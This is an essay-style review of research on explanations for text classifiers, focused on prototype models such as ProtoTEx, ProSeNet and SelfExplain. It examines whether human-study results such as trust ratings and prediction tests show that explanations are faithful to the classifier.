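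Sourati, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022) also adapted ProtoTEx without running a new user study. In *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments*, they used it to sort faulty arguments into 13 types, with 49 ordinary prototypes and one negative prototype. They conclude that explanations based on training examples are "easy to interpret" after discussing four arguments themselves, which they picked because a standard model got them wrong and the prototype model got them right. The prototype model classified only 57% of arguments correctly, so four random cases would have included between one and two mistakes on average.

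Even among the four successes, the resemblance is not always clear. The two examples displayed for "Everyone knows that teenagers are lazy" are a warning that a housing development on Sunny Lake will lead to a resort and then to the loss of the wilderness, and a claim that Michael will never make it without the rest of the Jackson Five. All three are labelled "faulty generalization", but the lake argument is more like a slippery slope. A matching test could use other faulty generalizations as the wrong options, so participants would have to recognise more than the shared label.

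## Did good human results show that the explanations were faithful?

A larger study with better controls could show that prototype explanations help people without showing that the explanations describe the classifier correctly. The ProtoTEx paper treats these as separate questions. It argues that the model's design makes its explanations faithful, so the user studies only had to test whether the explanations were useful.

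### "Faithful by design"

Das and colleagues call ProtoTEx's explanations "faithful by design" because the model's predictions depend only on a weighted sum of distances to prototypes. They contrast this with models that retrieve similar training examples but do not use them to make predictions.

The premise is correct, because the prototypes do determine the verdict. A separate program that explains an existing network offers no such guarantee.

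However, the same argument would apply to an ordinary classifier. BART-large without prototypes also ends in a weighted sum of the numbers its encoder produces. A list of the largest terms would describe that step exactly, but nobody could understand it. Prototypes improve on the list because a training sentence can represent each term. The sentence itself doesn't enter the sum, so deleting all the training sentences from a finished ProtoTEx model wouldn't change any of its verdicts.

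The displayed sentence only approximates its prototype, and a simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a prototype lies at 0 on a line and its displayed example lies at 1. One input lies at 0.8 and another at −0.8. By ProSeNet's formula, both have the same similarity to the prototype:

$$\exp(-0.8^2) = \exp(-(-0.8)^2) \approx 0.53$$

The prototype therefore adds the same amount to both scores, and the reader sees the same sentence both times. But the similarity between the input and that sentence is 0.96 in one case and 0.04 in the other. A researcher could measure how often this matters by replacing the prototypes with the displayed examples and counting how many verdicts change. When Friedrich and colleagues made a similar replacement, one model lost six points of accuracy on Yelp reviews, so the difference between a prototype and its displayed example can be large enough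 to affect verdicts.

ProtoTEx also rescales the distances with instance normalisation, which in its standard form would subtract the average of an input's distances and divide by their spread. An input at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from three prototypes would then get the same scores as one at distances of 101, 102 and 103. The display would present the nearest examples as similar in both cases, although the second input is far from all three prototypes.

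Even a displayed example that matches its prototype exactly doesn't show why the encoder placed the input nearby. For example, an encoder might group reviews by whether they contain an exclamation mark. For the input "The soup was lovely!", the display might then show "Lovely soup, kind staff!" The reader would naturally conclude that praise for the soup had mattered to the classifier, which would be false even though the arithmetic is exact.

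Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network gives some words more weight than others. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### The case against judging faithfulness by human approval

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge whether an explanation sounds reasonable but not whether it is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against the correct labels. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to describe how the model went wrong, so it may look strange.

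The argument also applies to how well people perform with an explanation. In an invented example, a program highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they perform better, accepting more of the right answers and rejecting more of the wrong ones, even though the highlights are random.

A real program wouldn't know which answers were wrong, but it could use the model's confidence as a rough guide. Any link between how convincing the highlights look and how often the model is right would help users. Better decisions therefore show that an explanation contains a useful signal, but not that it describes the model's reasoning.

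### Predicting mistakes as evidence

This argument is less convincing when people have to predict a classifier's mistakes on new inputs. If people randomly assigned to see explanations predict more of these mistakes than people shown only the same inputs and outputs, the explanations must have given them information about the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe a related test. Some explanations are small models, such as decision trees, and researchers can measure their fidelity, which is how often they give the same output as the original model. For explanations that can't produce outputs, Jacovi and Goldberg cite forward prediction by people as a way to get a similar score. They present this as an approach in use and don't necessarily endorse it, but it is hard to reconcile with a complete ban on human evidence.

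People can predict a classifier's verdicts without knowing how it reaches them. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains an exclamation mark and negative otherwise, but users are told that it checks for the word "amazing". If 95% of reviews contain both or neither, someone who believes this explanation will predict 95% of the verdicts correctly. They will even predict some of the classifier's mistakes, such as a positive verdict on "Amazing how bad this was!"

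If an explanation confuses the effect of "amazing" with that of an exclamation mark, an edit that removes the mark but keeps the word would reveal the error. A prediction test is therefore good evidence of faithfulness only if its inputs distinguish the explanation from other accounts of the model that fit ordinary data equally well. Hase and Bansal's program chose word swaps at random from those with the required effect on the verdict, so it didn't specifically look for such inputs. A low score is also hard to interpret, because people may forget a faithful explanation or fail to apply it.

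### How an unfaithful explanation could succeed

The table gives an invented example for each measure used in the prototype studies.

| Measure | Unfaithful explanation that could score well |
|---|---|
| Matching | A search program shows the training review that shares the most words with the input, without using the classifier. |
| Ratings | The display shows well-written reviews of the same dish, although the classifier responded only to punctuation. |
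| Trust | An accurate classifier shows the same reassuring sentences with every verdict. |
| Error detection | The program shows sensible examples when the classifier is confident and irrelevant ones when it is not. |
| Help with the task | An expert chooses clear examples of propaganda that the classifier never used. |
| Forward prediction, with an explanation of the test input | The program shows five arbitrary texts that carry the predicted label. |
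| Forward prediction, on new inputs | The explanation names a word that usually appears together with the real cause. |
| Counterfactual prediction | The explanation names the same wrong word, and every edit removes both that word and the real cause, or neither. |

The search program and the expert don't need the classifier at all, and the five arbitrary texts require only its prediction. But someone who invents an explanation that helps people predict outputs on new or edited inputs has to know something about how the classifier responds to different texts. Tests of these two kinds of prediction are therefore much harder to pass with an unfaithful explanation, especially if competing explanations predict different outputs for the inputs used.

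Prototypes scored highest with proto-lm on film reviews and ProtoTEx on beer reviews. Both tests were the easier kind, in which people saw an explanation of the same classifier output they had to predict. In Hase and Bansal's harder tests, prototypes produced no significant gain on film reviews.

### ProSeNet's repaired prototypes

ProSeNet provides a partial test of whether human agreement tracks faithfulness. After Ming and colleagues repaired its prototypes, agreement with people rose while accuracy barely changed, though the rise could be due to chance.

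Both versions calculated their verdicts with the same formula and took their prototypes from training reviews, so by the argument from design, their explanations were equally faithful. Either agreement measures something other than faithfulness, or the argument leaves out part of what makes an explanation faithful.

Ming and colleagues also retrained the encoder around the new prototypes, so the classifier may have started comparing reviews more as people do. It therefore doesn't follow that the original explanations were unfaithful or that the new ones were merely cosmetic.

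The similar accuracy doesn't rule this out. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 4.5% of reviews can disagree on up to 9% if they make different mistakes. Even two models with identical predictions could reach them differently. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that some faithfulness tests assume that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. On that assumption, different explanations for two such models would be evidence of unfaithfulness, but with ProSeNet they could equally reflect a real change in the model.

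The researchers could get a clearer answer without retraining the classifier. They could replace only the displayed sentences with ones that people find more similar to the inputs but that lie further from the prototypes. If agreement rose, people would be favouring less faithful explanations.

### Training phrases that did not decide the verdict

In *SelfExplain*, Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) tested a model that also shows similar pieces of training text. Its encoder turns a film review into a list of numbers, and an ordinary final layer calculates the verdict from them. Another layer retrieves the training phrases closest to the review. During training, this layer also predicts the label from those phrases, and its errors help to adjust the encoder. Once the model is trained, switching off the retrieval would leave every verdict unchanged, because the verdict comes from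 the ordinary layer.

The phrases still reveal the verdict. In one test on film reviews, the layer that used the phrases agreed with the ordinary layer every time. In another, a separate classifier given only the retrieved phrases predicted 93% of the labels correctly, compared with 90% for one given the full reviews. For a negative review that complained about the lack of a compelling story, the model retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed", which suggest failure but have nothing to do with storytelling.

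Fourteen computer science graduate students compared explanations of 50 reviews. They gave SelfExplain higher average trust ratings than two rival methods and found its explanations easier to understand and better at justifying the model's prediction. The ratings covered important phrases from the review as well as the retrieved training phrases, so they can't be attributed to the training phrases alone. But they show that people can trust an explanation that includes similar training text even when the model doesn't calculate its prediction from that text.

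Rajagopal and colleagues also ran a prediction test with 16 reviews, balanced between right and wrong verdicts. Three judges predicted the model's output with and without explanations, and performed 22% better on average with them. However, the explanations were for the same verdicts the judges had to predict, so a judge could have guessed a verdict from whether the retrieved phrases were positive or negative.

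SelfExplain's phrases show roughly where the encoder placed the review, and the prediction depends on that position. This makes the phrases partly faithful, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. ProtoTEx's explanations are more closely linked to its predictions because it computes those predictions from its prototypes. However, the sentences it displays, like SelfExplain's phrases, are not part of the computation.

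### Truthful and random highlights

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied how faithful the explanations were. Their 286 participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then with verdicts from a classifier that was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants saw four highlighted words that had influenced the verdict, some saw four random words highlighted, and others saw no highlights.

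The researchers checked the highlights by giving each classifier only the four highlighted words. With truthful highlights, the classifiers repeated their original predictions at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for random highlights. The truthful highlights for the 76% accurate classifier could hardly have failed this check. That classifier counted every word equally toward one class or the other, and the truthful highlights included only words that had counted toward its prediction, so it was bound to get a perfect score.

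The average trust scores below come from Papenmeier's (2019) thesis on the same experiment, *Trust in automated decision making*. Participants answered 19 questions on a five-point scale.

| Classifier's accuracy | Truthful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| 3% | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

People trusted the most accurate classifier equally with truthful and random highlights. With about 32 people in each condition, the margin of error for that comparison is roughly 0.2 points, so a small difference is still possible. Random highlights reduced trust in the 76% accurate classifier by about 0.4 points, but there was no sign that truthfulness affected trust in the other two cases.

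The drop in trust doesn't show that people could detect an untruthful explanation. Randomly highlighted words are often irrelevant as well as untruthful, so participants may only have noticed that the highlights made no sense. Showing another group highlights on swear words that the classifier had ignored would have helped to tell whether people were responding to truthfulness or relevance, because those highlights would look sensible but be untruthful.

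Participants' sense of understanding a classifier was also a poor guide to whether its explanations were faithful. They reported the greatest understanding of the 97% accurate classifier when they saw no highlights (4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for truthful highlights). For the 3% accurate classifier, truthful highlights gave the lowest score of any condition, 2.47. An accurate explanation of a classifier that is nearly always wrong may well be confusing.

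### When the most trusted explanation is also accurate

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, measured both people's opinions and the technical accuracy of four explanation methods for a classifier of film reviews. Logistic regression and a decision tree approximate the whole classifier with a simpler model, while LIME and Anchors explain individual predictions, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Of the 42 participants, 39 gave a valid answer when asked which explanation they trusted most.

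| Method | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Trust votes | Automatic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.04 | 27 | agrees with 99% of verdicts |
| Decision tree | 2.96 | 9 | agrees with 76% of verdicts |
| Anchors | 2.62 | 1 | rules correct 65% of the time |
| LIME | 2.55 | 2 | correlation of 0.92 with the effect of changing words |

The most trusted method also imitated the classifier very closely, so good human results and high fidelity can occur together. But LIME did well on its own automatic test and still received the lowest satisfaction score, while the decision tree came second even though it disagreed with the classifier on about a quarter of reviews. The automatic measures differ too much to compare all four methods on one scale.

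Participants also had little chance to notice whether the explanations were faithful. Each person rated how satisfying the explanations for one review were and chose the most trustworthy explanation for another. Some who chose the decision tree said that its words were "really related to the movie" or sounded like a review. Someone could find an explanation plausible for these reasons without knowing anything about the classifier.

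The more recent *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from how understandable an explanation is and how much it helps people reach their goals, and argues that no single measure is sufficient for every task. For prototypes, researchers could measure the distance between each prototype and its displayed example, then check whether people give lower ratings when that distance is large.

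### Explanations that did not improve decisions

A poor human result is no better a test of faithfulness than a good one. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, asked people who worked in legal roles to check statements against confidentiality agreements. A language model provided verdicts and confidence scores. Some participants also saw highlighted words, and others saw the three training examples estimated to have influenced the verdict most. All three groups in the table received feedback on their answers.

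| Added explanation | People right when the model was right | People right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| Highlighted words | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| Influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

The explanations did not clearly improve decisions. People seem to have agreed with the model slightly more often with explanations, whether it was right or wrong, but the figures for when the model was wrong probably represent only about 7 correct answers out of 26 without explanations and 4 out of 26 or 27 with them. The influential examples could have been faithful and still not have helped someone interpret a contract. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so the result does not show whether the explanations were faithful.

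In a smaller study, 43 people reviewed only cases that the model had probably got wrong, and the researchers warned them about this. Several said the highlights had helped them find the relevant part of the agreement. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues infer that the model had found the right evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. That may be true, but the inference assumes the highlights were faithful. The researchers suggest comparing them with highlights on words that appear in both the statement and the agreement, which a program can find without using the model. If those helped people just as much, the benefit would not be evidence of how the model had reached its verdict.
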